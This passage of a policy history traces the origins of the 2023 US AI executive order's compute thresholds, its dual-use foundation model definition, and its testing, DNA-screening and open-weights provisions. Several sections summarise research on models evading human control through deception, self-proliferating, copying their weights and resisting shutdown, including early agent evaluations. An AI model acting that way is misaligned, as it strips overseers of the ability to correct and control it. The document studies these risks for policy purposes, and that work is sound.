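Clark then added 50% for bugs and breakdowns, which brought the total to $104 million. For the older A100 chip, he estimated $119 million before adding the 50%. Anderljung and colleagues had also estimated nearly $100 million or more. These figures cover only the computing for the final training run, not salaries or earlier experiments. That helps explain how GPT-4, a smaller model, could have cost much more than $100 million, as Sam Altman said it did.

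A price this high kept universities and most startups outside the rules in 2023, but it wouldn't do so indefinitely. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys from AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $10 million after seven years.

The order also left some doubt about which operations to count. Developers usually do most of the computation in one long training run and then adjust the model with further training, for instance on examples that people have rated. Heim and Koessler found that these later stages typically added around 1 percent to the total, and about 14 percent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. They recommended not counting them, but later training and other improvements after the main run could make a model as capable as one trained with 5 to 20 times the compute. A model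 trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could therefore match an unimproved model at the threshold and still be exempt.

### The threshold for computing clusters

The order's threshold for models counted total operations, but people often confuse it with the threshold for clusters, which measured operations per second. *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, a 2024 Associated Press article published by KSL, gives the model threshold as 10^26 operations per second. A machine that fast would equal a million clusters running at the order's threshold speed.

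A cluster exactly at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would take 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, or 29 days at the 40 percent efficiency Clark assumed. Under the Federal Register text, the threshold applied only to machines in a single data center that were joined, directly or through one another, by connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. This follows the same logic as the chip controls' limit on data exchange. A company that divided its chips between two sites could stay below the threshold at each.

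The RAND witnesses had proposed counting chips. The table converts their figures using the chip speeds in Clark's calculation.

| | H100 chips, 8-bit numbers | A100 chips, 16-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Chips needed to reach the order's threshold | About 50,000 | About 320,000 |
| Speed of Alstott's 10,000 chips, as a share of the threshold | 20 percent | 3 percent |
| Speed of Matheny's 1,000 chips, as a share of the threshold | 2 percent | 0.3 percent |

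The order's threshold was thus at least five times as high as Alstott's and at least 50 times as high as Matheny's. Chip counts soon go out of date as chips improve, which is a reason to measure speed instead but doesn't explain why the drafters chose such a high speed.

It also left a gap between the two reporting rules. At 40 percent efficiency, a company could perform 10^26 operations in three months on about 16,000 H100s, less than a third of the number that would require it to report the cluster. Commerce could not have relied on its list of clusters to find every developer that should have reported a model. Alstott's figures were more consistent with each other, since 10,000 H100s would take a little under five months to train a model at his threshold.

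The gap was worse for foreign customers of American cloud companies. Until Commerce set its own conditions, the cloud provisions covered a training run only if it both exceeded 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster above the speed threshold. A foreign company could have avoided the planned reports by renting fewer chips for longer. The reports were therefore a poor way to detect a hostile group secretly training a powerful model on rented machines, if that was what the drafters feared.

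### The lower threshold for biology

The order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". These data are strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA or the chains of amino acids that make up proteins. A model can learn patterns in these sequences much as a language model learns patterns in text. Scientists use such models to predict how a protein will behave or to design a new one.

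This threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, and reaching it would cost a thousand times less. On Clark's assumptions, 10^23 operations would cost about $70,000, or $104,000 with his allowance for problems. A hundred H100s could do the work in about two weeks. The argument that a compute threshold spares universities and small companies therefore doesn't apply to biology.

The biological threshold was also much closer to the amount of compute developers had already used. Heim and Koessler report that by July 2024 one biological model had an estimated training compute above 10^23 operations, while no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. They also say that specialized biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. A hundredth of GPT-4's estimated compute is 2 × 10^23, so drafters who wanted to cover the largest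 biological models could have arrived at 10^23 by similar reasoning, though this is only a guess.

Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold made sense for biological models at all. Researchers had much less evidence than they did for language models that larger models were reliably more capable, and data quality seemed to matter more. Another problem was that the order didn't define "primarily." A model trained on 60 percent genetic sequences and 40 percent English text would presumably fall under the lower threshold. With the percentages reversed, the developer could use a thousand times as much compute before having to report.

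The lower threshold doesn't seem to come from the proposals that contained 10^26. Alstott warned senators about engineered pandemics, but his two biological recommendations concerned companies that make synthetic DNA. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately excluded narrow scientific models, even dangerous ones, from their definition because they thought more targeted rules would suit such models better. The threshold also fits poorly with the order's own definition of a dual-use foundation model, which covers models "trained on broad data". This suggests that someone with a particular interest in biology added the provision to a framework that others had designed for general-purpose models. No drafter appears to have said who that was.

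### Who chose the numbers?

The case that RAND influenced the 10^26 threshold is stronger than for the other two. Matheny and Alstott had both used the figure in public before the signing. Politico reported that RAND staff gave the White House drafts. If the figure was also in those drafts, officials could have kept it.

But anyone who wanted to cover the next generation of models with a round power of ten would have arrived at 10^26 from the public estimates of GPT-4's size. A match on the cluster threshold would have been more revealing, because 1,000 and 10,000 chips are fairly arbitrary choices. That threshold didn't match, so the drafters either calculated it themselves or took it from someone else, possibly from an unpublished RAND document.

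The figure could also easily have reached officials through people they already knew who had worked on or read the Anderljung paper. One of its 24 authors was Teddy Collins, the former White House official who later returned there. The authors had discussed a draft at a workshop, so some of its ideas were circulating before July, and they thanked Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy and Jack Clark, among others, for comments. These connections don't show that Collins passed the figure on to officials, and the paper warns that an author may not agree with everything in it.

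The list of authors also makes it hard to attribute the figure to the catastrophic-risk community alone. It includes employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and three of the six lead authors worked for the first two. These companies would have to file the reports, and they knew better than anyone how large their next models would be. A threshold just above what their existing models had used could have appealed to them as well as to people worried about catastrophe.

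Public comments from people who work on such rules give little information about how the threshold was set. The Associated Press article reports that the people who wrote them consider the threshold an imperfect way to separate current models from more powerful successors, but it doesn't name these people, and it also covers a California bill that used the same figure. Yacine Jernite, who led policy research at the AI company Hugging Face, told the news agency that the measure had emerged in "good faith" before the order, but didn't say where it came from. The 10^26 figure most likely came from a small group of specialists, inside and outside government, who read one another's drafts and were all trying to describe a model slightly larger than GPT-4.

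## 2023: how weapons, loss of control and open models entered the order

The 10^26 threshold determined which developers had to report. The dangers officials had in mind are clearer from the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, its list of testing topics, and its provisions on synthetic DNA, weapons tests and openly released models. Only some of these trace back to people who feared losing control of AI.

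### The definition, clause by clause

The Federal Register text first describes the general features of a dual-use foundation model. Such a model is trained on broad data, generally through self-supervision, in which the correct answers come from the data itself, as when a model learns to predict the next word of a text. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights, and is useful in many contexts. Much of this description follows the definition of a "foundation model" that Stanford researchers published in 2021. "Dual-use" is an export-control term for goods with both civilian and military uses.

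The model must also perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The definition gives three examples of how a model could do this:

- making it much easier for people without expertise to create, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets
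- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation"

A model could qualify even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses. In CNAS's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), a set of expert notes on the order, defense analyst Paul Scharre explained that training a foundation model can cost tens of millions of dollars, but a few hundred dollars of further training can often change its behavior, including its refusal to help with dangerous tasks. Scharre called all three risks "somewhat speculative", though he thought the best existing models showed early signs of the abilities involved.

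The first two examples, which both involve a person who uses a model to cause harm, could have come from almost any national-security office. The third describes a model that deceives the people in charge of it, which weapons and cybersecurity specialists had much less reason to think about. This idea came mainly from research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Many people in the catastrophic-risk community had spent years on that research, so the third example is the clearest sign of the community's influence on the order.

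The clause is slightly ambiguous because it doesn't specify who would evade control. It could mean a model or, read alongside the other two, a person who uses a model to hide something from a supervisor or regulator, though its most likely source is plainly about models.

### The wording of *Frontier AI Regulation*

That source is the July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, which also suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations. Three of the paper's four examples of dangerous capabilities have counterparts in the order.

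| Danger | Anderljung and colleagues | The order's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | A non-expert could design and synthesize new biological or chemical weapons | Non-experts could more easily design, synthesize, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Cyberattacks | Unprecedented offensive abilities that could cause catastrophic harm | Powerful attacks through automated discovery and exploitation of flaws |
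| Loss of control | "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" | "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" |
| Disinformation | Highly persuasive material tailored to individuals | Not listed |

The match on loss of control is by far the closest. Many people could independently have written that AI might escape human control, but few would have added "through means of deception" and then "obfuscation". Someone who worked on the definition had probably read the paper or a text that drew on the same source. The drafters may have left out disinformation because the order dealt with AI-generated content separately, or because testing models for persuasive speech would have invited accusations of censorship.

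Because the paper was revised in November, there is a little doubt about whether this wording predates the order, as there is about the threshold. However, a summary by Anderljung and two co-authors also lists "evading human control" as an example. It almost certainly predates the order, because it uses the old name of Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government renamed in September 2023. The summary doesn't contain the phrase about deception and obfuscation.

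The match also doesn't show who brought the wording to the White House. Teddy Collins co-wrote the paper, but an official could have found it without knowing him or his co-authors. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* describes it as the main existing paper proposing regulation of this kind, so anyone looking for a definition would probably have found it.

An official could have copied the clause without sharing the fear, perhaps simply to make the list of examples complete. The fear is tentative even in the paper. According to a footnote, it is unclear whether models will become inclined to deceive their users, but it would be rash to dismiss the possibility.

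The clause was also one of the order's less consequential provisions, though it was the one that most clearly came from the catastrophic-risk community. It had little immediate legal effect because the interim reporting duty depended on computing power and the interim testing topics didn't include deception.

### Research on dangerous capabilities

The interim topics did include self-replication, which also came from research on losing control of AI. In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed testing whether a model had abilities that could cause extreme harm and whether it was inclined to use them harmfully. It defined "extreme" as damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or comparable political disruption.

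"Model evaluation for extreme risks", a 2023 paper, listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattack, deception, acquiring weapons and "self-proliferation". A model capable of self-proliferation might break out of the system it runs on, earn money, rent cloud computing and operate many other AI systems, or copy its own weights to another machine. Testers would also examine a model's inclinations, checking for signs that it resisted being shut down or pursued goals its developer hadn't given it.

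Shevlane and colleagues were a mix of company employees and outside researchers, including Jack Clark of Anthropic and Yoshua Bengio. Seven of the 21 also contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*, so the similarities between the two papers aren't independent evidence that officials were hearing the same thing from many sides. The group wanted worrying test results to delay or pause training, and thought an outside auditor or regulator might eventually have to approve risky projects, whereas Biden's order required only reports.

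Some of this testing had already begun. ARC Evals (now METR), a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, described its work with GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (17 March 2023). Beth Barnes, who led the team, wrote that it was testing whether models could gain resources on their own and evade human oversight. She didn't think existing systems were capable enough to pose very large risks, but thought this could change quickly.

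*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) describes four simple agents the researchers built, each combining a language model with tools that let it take actions, such as running commands on a computer. They gave the agents 12 tasks related to acquiring resources, copying themselves and adapting to unexpected problems. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In its announcement, ARC Evals called the work a pilot study. A model that failed with simple tools might succeed with better ones, so the results were limited evidence about the next generation of models, which the order was meant to cover.

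### What the companies promised in July

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the eight voluntary commitments listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies would have internal and external testers red-team their models, share information about risks with governments and one another, and protect unreleased model weights. They would also reward people who reported flaws, develop ways to identify AI-generated audio and images, and publish their models' abilities and limitations. Finally, they would research harms such as bias and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

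The commitments on particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than any then available, and no agency could enforce them. Eight more companies joined the commitments in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

The red-teaming commitment named five subjects that deserved significant attention. Four of them reappear in the order's interim topics, in the same sequence.

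| Subject | July commitments | The order's interim topics |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Lowering barriers to biological, chemical and radiological weapons | Lowering barriers to biological weapons for non-state actors |
| Cyberattacks | Finding flaws, exploiting them and using them in operations | Finding flaws and developing ways to exploit them |
| Tools | Effects of tool use, including control of physical systems | Using software or tools to influence real or virtual events |
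| Copying | Models making copies of themselves, or "self-replicating" | Self-replication or propagation |
| Society | Bias and discrimination | Not listed |

The drafters almost certainly started from this list. The White House had published it only three months earlier, and the sequence of the topics is hard to explain otherwise. They narrowed the weapons topic to biology and dropped bias. Neither list mentions deception, so the order's definition seems to have come directly from research, and its testing topics from the agreement with the companies.

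It is less clear who put self-replication into the July agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with ARC Evals, and employees of both had helped write the paper by Shevlane and colleagues. The companies may well have suggested a test they already had some experience with, but officials could also have read the research and asked for it. Either way, by October leading companies had publicly promised to test for self-replication, so an official could include it in the order without believing a model was likely to escape.

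### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The provisions on synthetic DNA have a much longer history. Laboratories routinely buy custom DNA from specialist companies, and in 2002 scientists in New York announced they had built poliovirus from such material. Suppliers can reduce the danger by checking each order against a list of worrying sequences and confirming that the customer has a legitimate use for it.

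The government first published guidance on screening in 2010, as a voluntary best practice. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), industry turned that guidance into standards, which it updated in 2017, and the government revised the guidance in 2023. All of this work was under way before ChatGPT's release.

Section 4.4 of the order gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 180 days to write a framework for screening synthetic DNA orders, covering which sequences to look for, how to check customers and how to report suspicious activity. Within another 180 days, agencies that funded life sciences research had to require recipients, as a condition of funding, to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework. The federal government funds so much biological research that a supplier that refused to screen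 would risk losing many of its customers. But the order didn't require suppliers to screen, so a buyer who spent no federal money could still go to one that didn't.

A supplier could qualify by attesting that it followed the framework. The Department of Homeland Security was to develop ways of stress-testing suppliers' systems and report on the results each year. In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that relying on self-attestation still left dangerous gaps, and asked for independent audits of how suppliers screen both sequences and customers.

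CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that screening based on lists will probably miss some future threats designed with AI, because a new sequence might be dangerous without closely resembling anything on a list.

The stricter rules that Alstott recommended would have required screening for DNA above a certain length, such as 50 base pairs, the unit of DNA length. His identity checks would also have covered customers who bought desktop synthesis machines, which let a laboratory make DNA without ordering it. The executive order addressed the same problem, but its basic idea could have come from the 2010 guidance alone.

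Biosecurity and the catastrophic-risk community overlapped somewhat, since Open Philanthropy had funded work on pandemics for years and Matheny had long worried about engineered viruses. But screening had support well beyond that community. In May 2025, four months after revoking Biden's AI order, Trump signed an order on biological research that required OSTP to update the screening framework. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, placed the order in a "longstanding bipartisan tradition" in *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*. Screening would probably have remained on the government's agenda even if nobody had worried about AI, but that doesn't explain why it was included in an order about AI.

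### The 2023 demonstrations and what later studies found

In February 2023, even Matheny still described biology and AI as largely separate problems. In *RAND President and CEO Presenting to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) warned that new biological tools could let someone construct viruses capable of killing millions, but the dangers he named for AI were cyber weapons and disinformation. Seven months later, Alstott testified that existing AI models could help non-state actors with biological attacks that would cause pandemics.

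Several demonstrations had connected the two subjects, though the first concerned chemistry. In 2022, researchers modified a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules. Anderljung and colleagues report that it proposed more than 40,000, including known chemical weapons. These were computer predictions, and only experts were likely to use such a specialized system. In 2023, another group connected a language model to the internet and a remotely controlled laboratory, and found that in some cases it did not refuse to plan and carry out the synthesis of illegal drugs and chemical weapons. In July, CNAS (2023) cited this kind of result as a reason for outside testing, since there was no straightforward way to find all of a system's dangerous abilities.

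The best-known biological demonstration was a class exercise at MIT, which Emily Soice, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues described in June 2023. Students without scientific training had an hour to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four possible pathogens and DNA suppliers that were unlikely to screen orders. This was a reason to include screening in an executive order on AI, because suppliers can refuse dangerous requests no matter where the customer got the idea. But the exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine, and nobody tested whether the students could have used the answers in a laboratory.

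Officials also heard such warnings directly. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, had briefed White House officials in 2023 on how chatbots could help someone make dangerous viruses, and brought test tubes to make the point. In July 2023, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told a Senate committee that, based on a simple extrapolation from existing systems, AI could greatly accelerate work on biological weapons within two to three years. In a comment published by CNAS, the analyst Bill Drexel said the order suggested the government was taking this threat very seriously, whether or not the warnings proved correct.

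Better-controlled studies came only after the signing. In January 2024, Christopher Mouton and colleagues at RAND published an experiment in which small teams spent up to 80 hours per person planning a hypothetical biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a chatbot. Experts who scored the plans found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in how workable their plans were. The same month, OpenAI reported a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students, half of whom could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. With GPT-4, experts scored about 0.9 points out of 10 higher on accuracy and students about 0.25 points higher, but the differences were not statistically significant.

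These results make Alstott's claim about existing models look too strong, at least if "assisting" means giving an attacker much more than the internet already does. But they come from small studies of planning and knowledge, and the models tested are long out of date. In 2025, Jasper Götting and colleagues gave AI models and expert virologists difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 model answered about 44 percent correctly, twice the experts' average. That May, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out that the model would give amateurs significant help with such weapons.

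Answering questions well is still different from doing the laboratory work, but the warnings of 2023 predicted later models more accurately than they described the models of that year.

### Weapons tests at the Energy Department

To check whether its model gives correct advice about nuclear weapons, a company needs information, much of which is classified. The Energy Department has that information because its laboratories design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons. Some of these laboratories also study biological and chemical threats.

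Biden gave the Department of Energy 270 days to develop a plan for testing AI models, and told it to carry out the plan as far as funding and the law allowed. The tests had to cover nuclear, biological and chemical threats, the spread of weapons, and dangers to energy supplies and critical infrastructure. They also had to be able to assess "near-term extrapolations" of AI's abilities. The department was to develop safeguards as well as tests, and to consult AI companies and outside evaluators. Because testing a model for dangerous knowledge can produce such knowledge, the order allowed this work only for the purpose of guarding against the threats.

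People worried about catastrophic AI risk had argued for outside testing, and this provision gave them some, though the order didn't require companies to submit their models to the department. The provision fits the department's existing work so well that an official there could easily have proposed it. No public record seems to show who proposed it.

The order also set two related tasks to improve the evidence. Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how AI might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its report to the president had to identify the types of models that posed a risk and recommend ways to regulate them, including possible requirements for safety tests. The Defense Department had to commission the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study how AI could increase or reduce biological risks. Biden was thus asking whether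 stronger rules were necessary while ordering the first reports from companies.

### Should developers publish their model weights?

Biden also asked for advice on openly released models. In July 2023, Meta had released Llama 2, whose weights people could download and modify. Meta could still sign the voluntary commitments that month because they protected only "proprietary and unreleased" weights. The order's reporting rules also suited such models poorly, because a developer had to report who possessed its weights and could hardly know this once thousands of people had downloaded them.

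The main argument for restricting the release of the most capable models is that a release can't be undone. A company that runs a model on its own computers can correct a fault, block a user or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it loses that control, as Alstott warned senators. The company's tests of the original model may also reveal little about the versions that people later make from it.

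Published weights also let universities and small companies study and adapt models that they couldn't afford to train. Independent researchers can look inside a model for faults and test safety methods without the developer's permission. The day after Biden signed the order, the Mozilla Foundation, which supports open software, published a letter signed by Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and others. The signatories argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and that rushing into the wrong regulation could concentrate power in a few companies.

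Much of this disagreement is about how capable a model must be before it is too dangerous to release openly. Anderljung and colleagues called open release of less advanced models "an important public good" and asked for more caution only with the most capable ones. Defenders of openness can accept that some imaginable model would be too dangerous to publish and still doubt that anyone had built one or that a regulator would recognize it. The crucial question is how much a published model adds to what an attacker could already do, and the biological studies show that this was hard to measure in 2023.

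People worried about catastrophe had helped to make the open release of models a subject for the government, but they didn't get a restriction in the order. Instead, the order gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report to the president on the risks and benefits, including the risk that users would remove safeguards and the value of open models for safety research. Commerce also had to recommend policies, which could be voluntary, regulatory or international. In July 2024, the department's telecommunications agency recommended that the government monitor the risks but not restrict open weights for the time being.

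## 2024 to 2026: what the rules did and what outlived the order

The recommendation on open weights came in one of many reports that agencies produced in the order's first year. The reporting duty had more legal force than almost anything else in the order, but it produced much less public information. Commerce applied it for about a year, never finished a permanent rule, and published nothing about what companies had told it.

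### Commerce's first demands for information

On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline to start requiring reports, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, that her department was using the Defense Production Act to survey companies. They had to tell Commerce whenever they trained a new large language model and share their safety test results. Three days later the White House confirmed that the requirement was in force, and Commerce published its proposed rule for cloud providers, which it hadn't finalized when Biden left office.

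A survey is a weaker tool than a standing rule, since a company that gets no questions may not realize it has to report. On 11 September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed one. Anyone in the United States who was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months, would have to notify the bureau every quarter. Owners of very large computing clusters would have the same duty. The bureau would then send questions about training, security and red-teaming, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

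The proposal kept the order's main thresholds for models and clusters, but it raised the networking speed that defined a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and left the lower threshold for biological models off its list of triggers. The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to have to report. The public had until 11 October to comment, and Biden's term ended before the bureau issued a final version.

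Nobody has published a list of the companies that reported. The Defense Production Act generally keeps such information confidential, so the lack of a list isn't evidence that companies ignored the survey. In September 2024, *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, found no publicly available model above the threshold, though some companies had probably started to build one.

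At least one company almost certainly had something to report. That month Elon Musk's company xAI announced that it was running 100,000 H100 chips in Memphis. At the chip's 8-bit speed, the cluster's theoretical maximum was twice the order's threshold:

100,000 × (2 × 10^15) = 2 × 10^20 operations per second

It is not publicly known whether xAI filed a report. There is also no public sign that any report led the government to act, though officials could have used one as a reason to ask a company for a closer look at its model.

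### The AI Safety Institute

The order doesn't mention the US AI Safety Institute, the government's best-known AI testing body. Vice President Harris announced the institute in London on 1 November 2023, two days after the signing. Commerce placed it inside NIST, where it took on work that the order had given NIST, such as guidance on testing models for dangerous abilities. Its director was Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser whom Commerce called a driving force behind the order's domestic provisions.

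On 16 April 2024, Raimondo named Paul Christiano the institute's head of AI safety. His job was to design and run tests of leading models for abilities that mattered to national security. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped develop the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team had tested GPT-4. In April 2023, he estimated a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover.

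This is probably the clearest case of someone from the catastrophic-risk community getting an official role in work connected with the order. The institute also had other kinds of expertise. Raimondo named Rob Reich, the Stanford political scientist who had met Biden at the Fairmont hotel, a senior adviser.

In March 2024, VentureBeat reported, citing unnamed sources, that some NIST employees had threatened to resign over Christiano because they feared his ties to effective altruism would damage the institute's objectivity. Like Matheny, Christiano had been a member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which he left to join the institute. Buchanan saw Christiano's background as an advantage. At the December 2024 event whose transcript CSIS published, he said that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share unreleased models partly because the institute had people who had invented some of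 the field's fundamental techniques, citing Christiano as an example.

The companies were free to refuse. Buchanan described the institute as "totally non-regulatory", and said employees at the companies wanted its help because they knew little about subjects like the overlap between AI and biology. Their August 2024 agreements gave the government access to major new models before and after release. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements didn't require anyone to publish an account of the tests, and didn't cover other leading developers.

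Still, more information became public through the institute than through the reporting system. In November and December 2024, the institute and its British counterpart released results from joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Officials may have learned more from the compulsory reports, but outsiders can't judge whether they did.

### Did agencies meet every deadline?

Buchanan told the CSIS audience, "We did 100 percent of those deliverables on time." The main source for this claim is the administration itself. In a Brookings (2024) review marking the order's first anniversary, Courtney Radsch wrote that agencies had completed all 150 requirements, citing the administration's own report card. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in September 2024 that agencies had met all 13 of the management and hiring requirements it checked,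 but its review did not cover the reporting rules.

The claim also depends on what counts as a deliverable. Buchanan's example was the memorandum on AI and national security. Biden signed it on 24 October 2024, almost three months after the order's 270-day deadline. But the order only required officials to submit a proposed memorandum by that deadline, so they may have met it. Similarly, Commerce met its duty to propose a cloud rule but never put one into effect. NIST's institute published draft guidance on the misuse of dual-use foundation models in July 2024 and was still revising it in January 2025.

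The Brookings reviewers cared more about what the work achieved. Aaron Klein praised the Treasury for going well beyond the report it had to write on AI and cybersecurity. Sorelle Friedler was more cautious about OMB's rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. She pointed out that an earlier Trump order already required agencies to list their AI systems, and that the Justice Department had listed only four in 2023. None of the four involved facial recognition, although the Government Accountability Office had found that the department used it extensively.

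Another reviewer, Cameron Kerry, thought the OMB guidance was perhaps the order's most consequential product. That guidance grew out of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. None of the reviewers assessed the reporting duty for large models, understandably, since almost no material on it was available.

### Revocation

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, which canceled dozens of Biden's actions. Some papers wrongly attribute the revocation to Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed three days later. That order required officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind anything that conflicted with the new administration's policy.

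With the order gone, Commerce no longer had instructions to collect reports on training runs and clusters or to update the threshold. It let the September proposal lapse. The department still had its older power to survey industry under the Defense Production Act, but there is no public sign that it used it to keep asking about large models.

One of Biden's last AI rules also used the threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule in January 2025 to control exports of the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May, before companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule.

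In December 2024, Buchanan predicted "far more continuity than not continuity" under Trump. He was partly right. In April 2025, OMB replaced its guidance on agencies' use of AI but still required them to test high-impact systems before using them. Support for DNA screening also survived.

The AI Safety Institute survived the revocation and kept its agreements with companies, partly because the order hadn't created the institute and the agreements were voluntary. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center continued to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and Lutnick also asked it to assess foreign AI systems.

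### The dispute over compute thresholds

By the time Trump took office, the 10^26 threshold had drawn considerable criticism. Ben Horowitz, a venture capitalist, called it a limit on "how much math you're allowed to do" and asked what would happen if curing cancer required a model above the threshold. Biden's order would have required the developer of such a model to send a report to the Commerce Department. Horowitz's objection was stronger against proposals that attached heavier duties to the same threshold, which by then included a bill in California.

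Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere, made the more technical argument in July 2024 that there was "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a proxy for risk and that the thresholds would probably fail. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told the Associated Press that the measure was already becoming obsolete because developers were doing more with smaller models. He also thought that a very widely used model deserved more scrutiny than an experimental one, whatever its size.

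In reply to Hooker, Heim and Koessler argued that she had misunderstood the purpose of a threshold, which was only to serve as an initial filter. Tests of a model's abilities would then help decide what safeguards it needed. Better measures existed, including *effective compute*, which adjusts for improvements in algorithms, but they were harder to calculate.

Biden's order used its threshold only as a filter. Scott Wiener, the California senator behind the bill, defended the figure similarly, saying it excluded many models known to be unable to cause critical harm. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organized the pause letter, conceded that the thresholds didn't capture exactly what their supporters wanted, but thought this was a poor reason to do nothing.

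Critics were partly right that the 10^26 threshold was arbitrary, since its supporters had picked a round number a little above GPT-4's training compute. But any fixed threshold would have had this problem. The more serious question is whether this one would catch the models that mattered.

### What happened after models reached 10^26

The research group Epoch AI estimated from public information that xAI used roughly 4 or 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 3, which probably made it the first publicly released model above the threshold. xAI released it in February 2025, four weeks after Trump revoked the order. Biden's reporting rules therefore never applied to a publicly available model, although they covered the planning and training of such models during 2024.

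Meanwhile, developers were getting more from less compute. On the day of the revocation, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model that used 37 billion of its weights for each word-piece and had been through 14.8 trillion word-pieces of text. The usual rule of thumb gives:

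6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about a thirtieth of the order's threshold. R1 needed more training on top of this, and much of its ability came from working through problems at length before answering. A threshold for training compute doesn't cover the computing a model does while people use it.

Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling paper that had impressed Buchanan, was by 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations for most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates of their compute had usually been too high. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in models' abilities to better algorithms.

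In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because a secret project would need fewer chips. The post also cited Anthropic's clarification that the figures included reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and gets feedback. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, noted that "most" allows for exceptions, and that Anthropic's largest models could still have exceeded 10^26.

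A rough calculation shows how quickly a fixed threshold can lose its meaning. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, then in the 37 months between the order and Kaplan's article, the compute needed to match a 2023 model at the threshold would have fallen to:

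10^26 ÷ 2^(37/8) ≈ 4 × 10^24 operations

The estimate is uncertain and comes from an earlier period, so the real figure could easily be two or three times higher or lower. But the threshold clearly needed to fall a long way to keep covering models as capable as those that had worried officials in 2023.

Hooker and Jernite were therefore right that the figure would soon be out of date. Heim and Koessler had expected the same problem and recommended regular updates, though they thought the link between a given threshold and risk might weaken only gradually. Their advice not to count later stages of training looks worse now that reinforcement learning has become so important.

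The evidence also weakens the main defense of compute thresholds, which is that they work as a first filter. A first filter can catch harmless models, because a closer look will clear them, but it fails if it misses some of the most capable ones. A threshold works better if it identifies companies, since a developer that has trained one model above 10^26 operations stays under supervision even when a later, more efficient model falls below the threshold.

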